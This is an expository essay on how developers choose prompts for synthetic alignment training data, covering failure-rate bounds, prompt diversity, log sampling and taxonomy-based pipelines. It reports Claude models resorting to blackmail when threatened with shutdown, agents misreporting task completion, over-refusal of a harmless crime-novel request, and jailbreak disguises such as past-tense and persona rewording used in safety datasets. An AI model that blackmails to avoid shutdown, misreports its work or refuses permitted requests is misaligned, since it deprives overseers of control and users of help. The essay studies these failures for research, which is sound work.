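# Choosing the prompts for synthetic alignment training data

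## What a prompt distribution is and how it enters synthetic alignment training

Large language models are first trained on a vast body of text. A second, much smaller round of training, called alignment training, shapes how they behave towards their users. It requires examples of situations and of good conduct in them. Writing these by hand takes time and money, so developers increasingly have language models write them. Synthetic alignment data consists of model-generated prompts, responses or scores used to train a model's values and conduct.

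A prompt is everything the model receives before it responds, including the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), the definitions of any tools it can use, the earlier turns of the conversation and the user's latest message. Any procedure for producing training prompts makes some prompts likely, others rare and many impossible, and these probabilities are its prompt distribution. Developers determine this distribution even if they don't think about it. The difficulty is choosing one that makes the trained behaviour hold on prompts that weren't in the training data.

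### One prompt through the pipeline

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an early version of the pipeline and illustrated it with a single request. That version replaced human judgements of harmfulness with a constitution, a written statement of principles that a model applies to responses.

In their example, the prompt is a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. A model trained only for helpfulness agrees and recommends an invented app. The pipeline then gives the same model a pre-written instruction to identify what was harmful or illegal in its response, and the model answers that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. After a second instruction to rewrite the response, the model advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble. The pipeline pairs the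 original request with this rewritten response and drops the first answer and the critique.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses these pairs to train the model to assign high probability to the stored response, given the stored prompt. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle from the constitution. Many thousands of these choices train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. An algorithm then adjusts the assistant to produce responses with higher scores. When people make the choices, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the same sequence of fine-tuning, reward modelling and optimisation. Bai and colleagues combined the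 two approaches, using human choices for helpfulness and model choices for harmlessness.

None of these steps can happen until the wifi request exists. In *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of such pipelines, Song (2026) formalizes the order as drawing a prompt from a distribution, drawing responses to it, and then scoring the responses. Song devotes nearly all of the survey to responses and scores, and lists prompt-level alignment among the open challenges. But if the distribution had contained no requests about computer networks, the model would have produced no bad answer about wifi, and the critique would have had nothing to correct. Training on requests about burglary or stalking might still have carried over to wifi requests, but nothing in the procedure checks whether it does.

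### The expected failure rate

The prompts on which a developer wants good behaviour make up the target distribution, which includes rare prompts and prompts that nobody has sent yet. Write p(x) for the probability of prompt x under the target distribution, and f(x) for the probability that the model's response to x is a failure. The expected failure rate is then

R = Σₓ p(x) · f(x),

with the sum running over all possible prompts. Training can change f. It has no effect on p.

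Training weights failures by how often it samples each prompt, rather than how often users send it. Liu and colleagues write the goal of reinforcement learning as the highest expected reward over prompts from a given distribution, usually with a penalty for straying far from the starting model. Call the training distribution q, and let the reward be 1 for an acceptable response and 0 for a failure. Leaving the penalty aside, maximising the reward means minimising Σₓ q(x) · f(x), where f(x) is the probability of failure on prompt x. A prompt with q(x) = 0 adds nothing to this sum, however often users send it. One of Song's design principles is that alignment reaches only the behaviours a pipeline samples. Song is referring to responses, but the principle applies at least as strongly to the choice of prompts.

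A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 99% of target prompts are ordinary chat, where the model fails 0.1% of the time, and the other 1% give it tools and a task to carry out alone, where it fails 20% of the time. The expected failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.3%, and two thirds of that comes from the rare group. Eliminating every failure on chat would lower the rate only to 0.2%. If the share of tool-using prompts then grew to 10%, the rate would rise to 2% without any change in the model.

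Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the harmlessness training environments for Anthropic's Claude 4 models were chats without tools. The models sometimes resorted to blackmail in test scenarios where they had access to email and faced a threat of shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether other parts of training had accidentally encouraged this, and concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. Their evidence is indirect. Better safety data helped, and the problem shrank as reinforcement learning went on, which should not have happened if the rewards were the cause.

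The target distribution is also partly unknown. Kutasov and colleagues concede that they cannot list and train on every scenario in which a model might misbehave. Records of past use don't contain the new kinds of prompts that new products bring.

The coverage of a training set is the share of the target distribution that lies close to some training prompt. It is undefined until we choose a measure of closeness. A common measure compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (Lingo and Chhajer, 2026) gives the example of "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel", which share no words but have nearly identical embeddings. The paper counts two texts as near-duplicates when the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.85. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and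 near 0 for unrelated ones. This kind of measure may miss differences that matter. Two prompts on the same topic can have similar embeddings even if one is a question in a chat and the other is an instruction to an agent with access to a bank account, and the model may respond to them very differently.

### Where the prompts come from

Bai and colleagues started with 42,496 human-written red-team prompts, conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to bait a model into writing harmful text. They showed a pretrained model a few of these at a time and had it write 140,335 more. For helpfulness, they used 135,296 human-written prompts. The reinforcement learning stage reused all these prompts and added nearly a million written by a model.

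| Prompts in *Constitutional AI* | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team, both stages | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness, both stages | 135,296 | 0 |
| Red-team, added for reinforcement learning | 0 | 491,142 |
| Helpfulness, added for reinforcement learning | 0 | 474,300 |
| Total | 177,792 | 1,105,777 |

Models therefore wrote about 86% of the prompts in the final stage, and 94% of the red-team prompts. The constitution played no part in choosing the prompts, and its principles were applied only after a prompt and a response existed. The red-team prompts consisted of what crowdworkers had thought to try and a model's imitations of those attempts.

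Later pipelines use the constitution earlier. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to construct conversations to which the constitution might be relevant, and to write and rank responses. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) adapted the pipeline of Kutasov and colleagues and used one model, Claude Opus 5, for every step. The model extracted principles from sections of the constitution, invented scenarios that put pressure on each principle, drafted and rewrote the documents, and scored them, producing a corpus of about 18,000 documents.

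In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) had one Claude model write questions that some rule in their constitution applies to. A small open model answered them with the constitution in its prompt, and the researchers kept only the answers that obeyed it. They fine-tuned the small model on those answers with the constitution removed from the prompt, then ran reinforcement learning using another Claude model's verdicts directly as the reward, without training a separate reward model.

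Some pipelines still take many of their prompts from real users. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) draws 300,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and adds 183,000 from two existing safety datasets. The pipeline uses the constitution only afterwards, when a model writes the responses.

### Why a large count need not mean variety

Prompts from a single model tend to resemble one another. Kutasov and colleagues list examples in the guidance they gave Claude for improving its drafts: many system prompts opened with "You are", and users introduced themselves by name and gave far more context than a person would. For a related set of documents, the instructions forbid seven common names, including Chen and Sarah, to avoid repetition.

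Part of the cause is that a model doesn't see what it wrote in response to earlier requests. Lingo and Chhajer asked a model 200 times for a batch of five exam questions, without showing it the earlier batches. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50. The figure was only 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so the amount of repetition depends heavily on the subject.

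Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, had the same problem in a pipeline where one model writes the prompts, answers them and ranks the answers. Without further guidance, 45.7% of its prompts were repeats. Assigning a different persona to each prompt reduced the share to 0.7%, and the resulting model won 72.3% of comparisons on a chat benchmark, against 62.5% for the model trained on the repetitive set. The benchmark uses a judge model to compare answers and does not directly measure safety. Filtering out repeats after generation can discard much of the data. In *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a work on evaluating Russian-speaking models, removing instructions that duplicated others in meaning cut a synthetic set from 78,000 to 26,000.

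Alignment training also seems to narrow what a model writes. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models with bare requests such as "Write a story". At least one of eleven words that are rare in published fiction appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and "lighthouse" alone appeared in 51.2%. In the training data for OLMo 3, an open model, the eleven words appeared in 3.0% of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, but in 8.0% and 10.9% of those for the two later stages, which train on preferences and rewards. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) also cites work that traces the loss of diversity to preference training.

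Typicality bias is a plausible mechanism for this narrowing. Annotators tend to favour responses that a base model already rates as likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct, so a reward model fitted to their choices scores conventional text higher. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews this evidence and cautions that narrowing is not universal, since output can also be more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset. Stories differ from alignment prompts, but a model that invents scenarios for a pipeline is also writing short fiction, with names, workplaces and plots.

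The effective number of ideas, exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ), where sᵢ is the share of idea i, is a better measure than the raw count. Three equally common ideas give a value of 3. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) applied the measure to 750 responses in which fifteen models gave metaphors for time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and the effective number of ideas was 6.2. It was 1.9 among the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor.

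Using several models adds less diversity than one might hope. Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the paper Schaeffer and colleagues were examining, gathered responses to open-ended queries from 25 models and found that the 50 most similar responses to a query came, on average, from about eight different models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that much of this similarity comes from the responses answering the same question. They do not dispute the concentration on rivers, but they show that changing the request reliably raises diversity. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) supports them with about 1.1 million poems from sixteen models, whose variety approached that of human poets when the request was unusual. The similarity therefore looks like a default that developers can counteract with some effort.

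*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that synthetic data is most useful in rare, difficult and safety-relevant situations, but that a model sampling its most likely text generates these least often. By the same argument, hand-written lists of scenarios cover only the situations their designer thought of.

### Five views

There are five views on how to choose q, and a developer can combine them. The first is that training prompts should match real use, so that the sum that training lowers is close to the sum that matters. The second is to build a taxonomy of the kinds of situation that matter and fix the number of prompts for each, which statisticians call stratified sampling. The third is to use a space-filling design, which needs no taxonomy and spreads prompts evenly through an embedding space so that no region is far from all of them. The fourth is adversarial sampling, which picks prompts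 that the current model fails or nearly fails, where f is large. The fifth view is that training prompts need not resemble target prompts as closely, because a model that learns the reasons for good conduct on quite different cases will apply them to new ones.

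## The case for prompts that match real use

If the training distribution q equals the target distribution p, the sum that training lowers is the expected failure rate. Each situation then counts in proportion to how often users meet it, without anyone having to decide which situations matter. Real prompts also include things that a designer wouldn't think to write, such as a pasted email with no question attached. Developers can't sample from p because it includes future prompts. The closest substitute is recent traffic, so in practice this view means drawing training prompts from usage logs or having a model write similar ones.

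Some of the best evidence for representative prompts comes from measuring models rather than training them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared two ways of using real ChatGPT prompts to forecast how a new model would behave after release. The first used a uniform sample of recent conversations, cutting each off after a user's message and having the new model write the next response. The second used prompts that OpenAI had picked because earlier models had misbehaved on them. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the uniform sample predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases and the hand-picked prompts in 7. Both sets came from real users, so realism alone can't explain the difference.

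For GPT-5.4, forecasts from the uniform sample were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would persist. A sample that works well for measuring failures also may not work well for reducing them, because a prompt that the model already handles well leaves little to correct.

### How InstructGPT got its prompts

The practice goes back at least to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), most of its prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not use prompts from customers' finished products. It removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept at most 200 from any one user. It then split the data by user, so that no user had prompts in both the training and test sets. This makes the test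 stricter than a random split would, since one customer may send many variants of the same request.

The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts, all from customers. In the related set that OpenAI used for its reward model, 45.6% of the customer prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and only 3.5% were classification tasks. The customer prompts did not match the traffic exactly, because OpenAI took at most 200 from each customer to keep the uses diverse.

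On customers' prompts, people preferred InstructGPT to a fine-tuned baseline 73.4% of the time. Against the same baseline, they preferred versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on two public collections of language tasks 26.8% and 29.8% of the time. The prompts are only one possible cause of this gap, because the answers in the public collections also differed and only InstructGPT was trained with reinforcement learning.

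The first InstructGPT models couldn't be trained on prompts from logs, because people seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which needed more careful prompting. Contractors wrote the initial prompts instead, basing some on the uses that people had described when applying for access. What people ask depends on what the current model can do, so one model's logs are an imperfect sample of how people will use the next.

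### How much mismatch a guarantee allows

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, prove a bound on the cost of a mismatch between training and target prompts. Their Corollary 5.8 depends on the density ratio, which compares how likely a prompt is under the two distributions. Let

C = maxₓ p(x) / q(x)

be its largest value over all prompts. If C is finite and the model learns from N comparisons between responses, its expected reward on target prompts falls short of the best achievable by at most an amount of order C/√N.

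The role of C is easiest to see with failure rates. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

R = Σₓ p(x) · f(x) = Σₓ [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) · f(x) ≤ C · Σₓ q(x) · f(x).

The failure rate in use is therefore at most C times the failure rate on training prompts. The rest of the guarantee covers training, where the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

Suppose that requests for help with a tax dispute make up 1% of use but 0.01% of training prompts, and that the requests themselves are alike in both. C is then 100, compared with 1 for matched prompts, so the bound is 100 times looser. Because the bound shrinks only with the square root of N, offsetting this would take 10,000 times as many comparisons. Actual failure rates can also differ by a factor of 100. If the model fails on every tax dispute and on nothing else, it fails on 0.01% of training prompts and 1% of prompts in use.

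With the numbers reversed, tax disputes make up 0.01% of use and 1% of training. Their ratio falls to 0.01, and the ratio for everything else rises to 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01, so the bound loosens by only 1%. Exact matching gives the smallest possible C, but adding extra rare prompts raises C only slightly, while neglecting a common type raises it greatly. The theorem therefore supports covering real use more strongly than it supports copying its proportions.

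The condition is also hard to check. Two distributions can look alike and still give very different probabilities to the same exact prompt, so the ratio means little until someone groups similar prompts. Liu, Lu and colleagues converted the prompts in their training data and in two chat benchmarks into embeddings of 1,536 numbers each. They plotted these along the two directions in which the training prompts varied most and concluded that the condition approximately held. The plots are weak evidence because they leave out the other dimensions, and because two sets of points can overlap even if one kind of prompt is a hundred times rarer in one set.

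The guarantee also depends on conditions that the choice of prompts can't ensure. The comparisons must cover good responses, and the reward model must be able to represent the true reward. However, the bound is a worst case and doesn't account for learning that transfers between types of prompts. A model that has learned to handle other legal disputes may do well on tax disputes with very few examples.

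### Real prompts against synthetic ones

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) directly compares real prompts with synthetic ones. Both arms started from the same model with 8 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. In one arm, this model wrote several responses to each of 120,000 further LMSYS prompts. A large reward model scored the responses, and the researchers trained the small model to prefer the highest-scoring response over a random one. In the other arm, the starting model answered synthetic prompts from a pipeline similar to those behind two existing datasets.

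The same reward model then scored both trained models on 1,024 held-out LMSYS prompts and 805 prompts from AlpacaEval, a separate chat benchmark. The win rates below are against the starting model, with 95% confidence intervals over three runs.

| Training prompts | Reward, LMSYS test | Win rate, LMSYS test | Reward, AlpacaEval | Win rate, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real (LMSYS) | 5.503 ± 0.016 | 70.5 ± 1.2% | 5.600 ± 0.006 | 71.6 ± 2.0% |
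| Synthetic | 5.487 ± 0.008 | 67.3 ± 1.0% | 5.635 ± 0.015 | 73.3 ± 1.1% |

Training on real prompts gave slightly better results on the LMSYS test. The starting model had scored 5.284, so synthetic prompts produced about 93% of the reward improvement that real prompts did, and the two intervals for reward overlap. The test also favours the real prompts, because its prompts come from the same collection and the researchers chose the training settings and the best checkpoint by performance on other LMSYS prompts. On AlpacaEval, synthetic prompts gave better results than real ones.

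This pattern fits the matching view quite well, if the view is only that training on a distribution helps most on that distribution. It gives no reason to think human-written prompts are better everywhere. The scores also measure general response quality, so a model could score higher without becoming safer.

In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that human-written prompts are better in general. They paired human-written prompts from LMSYS with new model-written responses and compared the result with Magpie, a family of datasets whose prompts are generated by a model given only the template that precedes a user's message. They used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores responses in 80 conversations from 1 to 10. Two of the comparisons held fixed the number of examples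 and the model writing the responses. In one, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 6.20 with human prompts and 5.61 with Magpie's, and in the other it scored 6.50 and 5.82.

These gaps are several times larger than the variation that Ma and colleagues report, but they measured that variation by sampling five responses per question from each trained model, so it leaves out differences between training runs. Sun and colleagues found that MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much during training to separate their two arms. One of the four base models that Ma and colleagues tried, OLMo-2, scored higher overall with a Magpie dataset (6.85) than with the human prompts (6.49). It still scored higher with the human prompts on the first turn of each conversation, and that Magpie dataset had the advantage of containing multi-turn conversations.

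Both experiments used synthetic prompts from older pipelines, and a better generator might close the gap. A bigger problem for alignment is that Ma and colleagues discarded every conversation flagged as toxic, because they were interested in how well models follow instructions. This removed many of the prompts on which harmlessness matters most.

### What the logs leave out

The situations in which a bad answer could do the most damage are rare in real use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A representative sample of 31,000 prompts, as many as InstructGPT used for reinforcement learning, would contain about three messages of the first kind and fifteen of the second. The expected failure rate counts a dangerous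 answer the same as a clumsy one, so failing on every message with signs of psychosis or mania would add only 0.01 percentage points to it.

A defender of matching can reply that the average should weight failures by the harm they cause. If c(x) is the harm from a failure on prompt x, training prompts could be drawn in proportion to p(x) · c(x). They would still be real prompts, and the density-ratio bound allows extra rare ones. I think this is right in principle, but it gives up the main attraction of matching, which was that nobody had to judge what matters.

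 Someone now has to set the costs and find the cases.

These rare cases are also hard to find. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. OpenAI therefore supplements its usage measurements with tests made of deliberately difficult conversations. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* uses a similar supplement in training, with a mix of 90% ordinary WildChat prompts, filtered to remove toxic ones, and 10% prompts from the two safety datasets. Reweighting logs cannot supply situations that have never occurred in them, such as the blackmail scenarios in Anthropic's tests.

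Logs also go out of date. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, measured how much this matters for WildChat, whose conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024. They had recent OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in current ChatGPT traffic. The old prompts predicted current rates to within a factor of about three on average. But for the six kinds of failure most connected with agents, such as misreporting whether a task is complete, the errors were about 37 times larger. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contained little resembling long work with tools.

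Fresher logs help with ordinary chat. When Williams and colleagues kept the model fixed and replaced conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment with ones from GPT-5.4's, the measured failure rates changed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Their data excluded Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and all API traffic, so the result may not extend to uses that are changing faster. The developer of a new product has to guess how people will use it, as OpenAI did from the applications for access.

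Privacy limits what developers can collect. OpenAI notified Playground customers that it might train on their prompts, and removed personal information from the training set. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and left out temporary chats and business accounts. WildChat's users agreed to the release of their conversations in return for free access to a chatbot. These precautions protect users but make the sample less representative. People who expect strangers to read a conversation may not mention their illnesses or legal troubles, and Sheahan and Carroll had expected this to make WildChat a weaker guide to current use.

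Imitating real prompts can partly solve the privacy problem. For InstructGPT's first prompts, one contractor turned applications for access into vague task descriptions without identifying details, which OpenAI used to protect the applicants' anonymity. A language model can now do the same with logs on a much larger scale. The rewritten prompts may keep the topics and their proportions but lose the odd details that made the real prompts valuable, and the model may replace those details with its own stock names and tidy explanations.

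## The case for dividing the prompt space by a written taxonomy

In stratified sampling, a developer lists kinds of situation (the strata) and sets the number of prompts for each (its quota). This lets the developer train on situations that are rare or absent in usage logs. The list is called a taxonomy and often has several levels. Ideally, every possible prompt belongs to exactly one stratum.

### Setting the quotas

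Survey statisticians have three standard rules. Proportional allocation gives each stratum its share of the population, and equal allocation gives every stratum the same number. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the third rule in 1934. It also considers how much the measured quantity varies within a stratum. With n prompts in total, stratum i gets

nᵢ = n · WᵢSᵢ / Σⱼ WⱼSⱼ,

where Wᵢ is the stratum's share of the population and Sᵢ is the standard deviation within it. If every prompt in a stratum gives the same result, a couple of samples are enough to learn it.

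The earlier hypothetical model fails on 0.1% of chat prompts (99% of use) and 20% of tool-using prompts (1% of use). When each result is either a failure or a success, the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), where f is the failure rate. That gives about 0.032 for chat and 0.4 for tool use, so Neyman allocation assigns 11% of the sample to tool use. The table shows how precisely 10,000 prompts would measure the overall failure rate of 0.299%, based on the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error.

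| Allocation | Chat prompts | Tool-using prompts | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,900 | 100 | 0.051 |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.045 |
| Neyman | 8,867 | 1,133 | 0.035 |

Proportional allocation would need about 21,000 prompts to match the precision of Neyman allocation. Rough quotas work nearly as well as exact ones. Using 1,500 tool-using prompts instead of 1,133 raises the standard error by less than 1%. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a Statistics Canada paper, proves that small departures from the best compromise between proportional and Neyman quotas also make little difference.

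### From measuring failures to reducing them

Neyman's rule can go badly wrong in training. A survey doesn't change the population, and the statistician later weights each stratum's result by its true share, whereas training changes the failure rate, and the quotas themselves determine how much each stratum counts. If the model failed on every tool-using prompt, the standard deviation for that stratum would be zero, and so would its quota. That is nearly right for measuring the failure rate, because there is almost nothing left to learn about it, but in training it would leave the worst problem uncorrected.

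Quotas for training need an account of how errors fall as examples accumulate. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled the error of a classifier on group i as

errorᵢ ≈ σᵢ² · nᵢ⁻ᵃ + τᵢ² · n⁻ᵇ + δᵢ,

where nᵢ of the n training examples come from that group. The first term shrinks only with examples from the group, the second shrinks with examples of any kind, and the third is error that no amount of data removes.

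If σ is the same for all groups and the aim is to minimise the average error weighted by Wᵢ, then at the best allocation an extra example reduces the weighted error by the same amount in every group. This means Wᵢ · nᵢ⁻ᵃ⁻¹ must be equal across groups, so the quotas are proportional to Wᵢ^(1/(1+a)). Since the exponent is below 1, rare groups get more than their share of use. With a = 1 and only two groups, a group that makes up 1% of use should get about 9% of the training set. Rolf and colleagues also found that giving extra weight to the few existing examples from a rare group helped less than improving the composition of the training set. This favours synthetic data, since a developer can generate more examples instead of reweighting old ones.

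The quotas matter only when the first term is large, and often it isn't. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned image and text classifiers on datasets of fixed size while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source.

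Alloula and colleagues found that the distance between groups in the model's internal representations, the vectors it computes from its inputs, was a better predictor of which groups would benefit from a larger quota than a group's rarity in the earlier training data or the model's initial accuracy on it. Neither of those was reliable. The study did not include chat models, but if the finding carries over, splitting fraud into ten kinds may gain little, while separating chats from tasks with tools may gain a lot.

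### Anthropic's layered pipelines

In their appendix, Kutasov and colleagues give perhaps the most detailed published account of such a pipeline. Their worked example produces documents that resemble internet text about Claude's constitution, and they note that the same method can produce conversations.

Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It then splits each type into subtypes, for example a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress, for several thousand in all. For each subtype, it can write several drafts in one context window, so it sees the earlier drafts as it writes the next. This addresses the cause of the repetition that Lingo and Chhajer measured. A new instance of Claude reviews and rewrites each draft, and a last step scores the results against the constitution and filters out the poor ones.

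Every layer includes a preamble that explains the purpose of the whole dataset. It specifies a range of tones, including criticism of the constitution. Stories that never mention the constitution are also welcome. The rewriting instructions tell Claude not to penalise a document for covering only a small part of the constitution. Otherwise, rewriting could turn thousands of distinct subtypes into similar overviews.

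The category tree also determines the proportions of different prompts. Kutasov and colleagues do not report quotas, but if each subtype gets the same number of drafts, sceptical French podcasts will be as common in the data as any other subtype, however rare they are on the internet.

A second pipeline produces prompts in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas. The top level of its taxonomy consists of principles. Claude receives the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worries the developers, which is a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. It lists relevant principles, then proposes types of prompt for each one. The instructions leave the types very open so that Claude explores widely. For each principle and type, Claude invents a scenario that would test the principle, then writes a system prompt and a user message.

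In one randomly chosen example, the system prompt instructs the model to give expert advice on protecting infrastructure while keeping humans in charge of critical decisions. The user designs security for a power grid, where staff must approve any defensive measure that might affect more than 10% of capacity. Attackers are exploiting the approval delay, and the user asks whether to raise the threshold to 20% or 25% for automated responses. The user has a good reason to weaken human oversight, which makes this a harder test than an openly harmful request.

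Claude then reviews the scenario, the prompt and a first response together, and rewrites the prompt. The guidance covers realism as well as the repetitive openings and self-introductions. Many system prompts claimed that the model had access to information that no tool supplied, so the model would point out the false premise instead of addressing the dilemma. The guidance suggests pasting the information into the user's message or explaining how the model would get it. If a scenario requires an unbelievable role, such as president of the United States, the prompt should openly ask for role-play. User messages should be shorter and less tidy, because people tend to dump information without organising it.

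Under the guidance, Claude should also preserve system prompts with goals that a poorly aligned model could misinterpret, and user messages that force a difficult decision. Realism was harder to achieve than these instructions might suggest. For example, the power-grid user writes four orderly paragraphs that include the history of the 10% rule and the number of customers who lost power in an earlier incident.

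Training on the advice prompts greatly reduced misbehaviour in Anthropic's blackmail tests. However, Kutasov and colleagues did not compare the layered pipeline with one without layers, so it is unclear how much the taxonomy contributed.

### Which divisions make a difference

Experiments that remove part of a taxonomy give better evidence. In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of harmful requests that vary in vocabulary, intent and jailbreak tactic (the trick a user tries to get past a model's safety training). They took 14 categories of intent, such as defamation and violent crime, from an existing safety classifier. A model without the usual safety restrictions wrote scenarios for each category, inferred what kind of person might be involved, and invented related people. It then played each of these people and wrote the questions they might ask.

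This produced 26,311 requests. Wu and colleagues sorted them into 100 finer categories and found a more even spread than in six existing datasets. The entropy was 6.21 bits, equivalent to 74 equally common categories, while the most even of the other datasets had 5.56 bits, or 47 categories. For a second version with 18,773 requests, they disguised the originals using six families of jailbreak, including translation into less common languages and rewriting in the past tense. They replaced an original request with a randomly chosen disguised version if that version got past Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

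They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 requests from each dataset, paired with safe responses. They counted an attack as successful if a judge model gave the answer the highest harm score. On average across seven test sets, 38% of attacks succeeded before fine-tuning, 7% after training on the TRIDENT requests, and 10% after training on WildBreak, the next best dataset. Wu and colleagues generated the responses for both datasets in the same way, so the prompts probably account for the difference.

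TRIDENT's lead is less impressive than the averages suggest. WildBreak gave lower success rates on two of the seven test sets, and a third consisted of TRIDENT's own requests. Part of the lead may also come from adversarial sampling, because the disguised requests had already worked on the model before it was trained on them.

The ablations are more informative, because each narrows one dimension and keeps the others roughly fixed. A model trained on only the first two categories of intent did somewhat better on those two than a model trained on all 14, but worse on the rest. When the researchers rewrote the requests in simpler words, the average success rate after training was 19%, compared with 12% for the original wording. The rate was 24% after training on past-tense disguises alone and 10% after training on a mixture of tactics.

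One of these test sets used a persona disguise, in which the request seems to come from a particular kind of person. Past-tense training gave no protection against this disguise. Attacks succeeded 49% of the time after it, compared with 44% before any fine-tuning and 9% after training on the mixture, which included persona disguises. Past-tense training did help on most of the other test sets, so some protection carried over to attacks it hadn't covered. But leaving out a stratum can still leave a model vulnerable to that kind of attack, and it is hard to predict how vulnerable.

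Dividing prompts by difficulty may matter more than dividing them by topic. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) wanted to preserve a model's safety training while fine-tuning it on an unrelated task, such as mathematics. They listed 38 safety topics, from animal abuse to copyright, and had the model generate 512 requests for each. They then filtered out near-duplicates, off-topic requests, and text that was unusually predictable or unpredictable. The model answered the remaining requests, and a safety classifier typically flagged fewer than 10% of the answers as unsafe.

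Fang and colleagues had the model replace the unsafe answers with refusals. Where there were enough requests that had drawn unsafe answers, they made up half of the safety examples, and requests the model already answered safely made up the other half. Safety examples were 10% of the fine-tuning data.

| Safety data mixed into fine-tuning | Harmful answers, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28% |
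| 38 topics, difficult cases removed | 4.99% |
| 38 topics, difficult cases corrected | 0.58% |

These figures are averages over five fine-tuning tasks. Broad coverage of topics helped a little, but the small minority of requests that the model had got wrong accounted for most of the improvement. The pattern depends on the model, though. OLMo 2, which was safer to begin with, gave harmful answers between 0.50% and 0.57% of the time whichever version of the data it received. Raising the share of safety data towards 30% increased harmful answers in most cases.

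The measure also doesn't count over-refusal, so a model could achieve a very low score by refusing far too much. One request counted as difficult was for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel. Many people would consider this harmless, but in the correction step the model is told that the request is harmful and asked to refuse.

It is also useful to separate prompts that a constitution clearly applies to from ordinary ones. If every training prompt invites a particular trait, the model may learn to show it only when invited. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to adopt 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving and deliberately misaligned. For each persona, they wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements and several prompts for each statement. They used a larger model to extend the list of prompts, then mixed in LIMA, a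 general instruction dataset.

A teacher model with the constitution in its system prompt answered all these prompts, and the small models learned to prefer its answers to their own. In a second stage, the small models trained on self-descriptions they had written and on conversations with copies of themselves.

Maiya and colleagues report that the constitution-related prompts made the first stage much more efficient, but they give no figures. The general prompts may spread a persona beyond the topics in its constitution, although no experiment left them out. Many of the misaligned persona's training answers to the general questions from LIMA were subtly wrong, and the Llama version's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.4% to 53.9%. With the loving persona, the score fell only to 65.3%.

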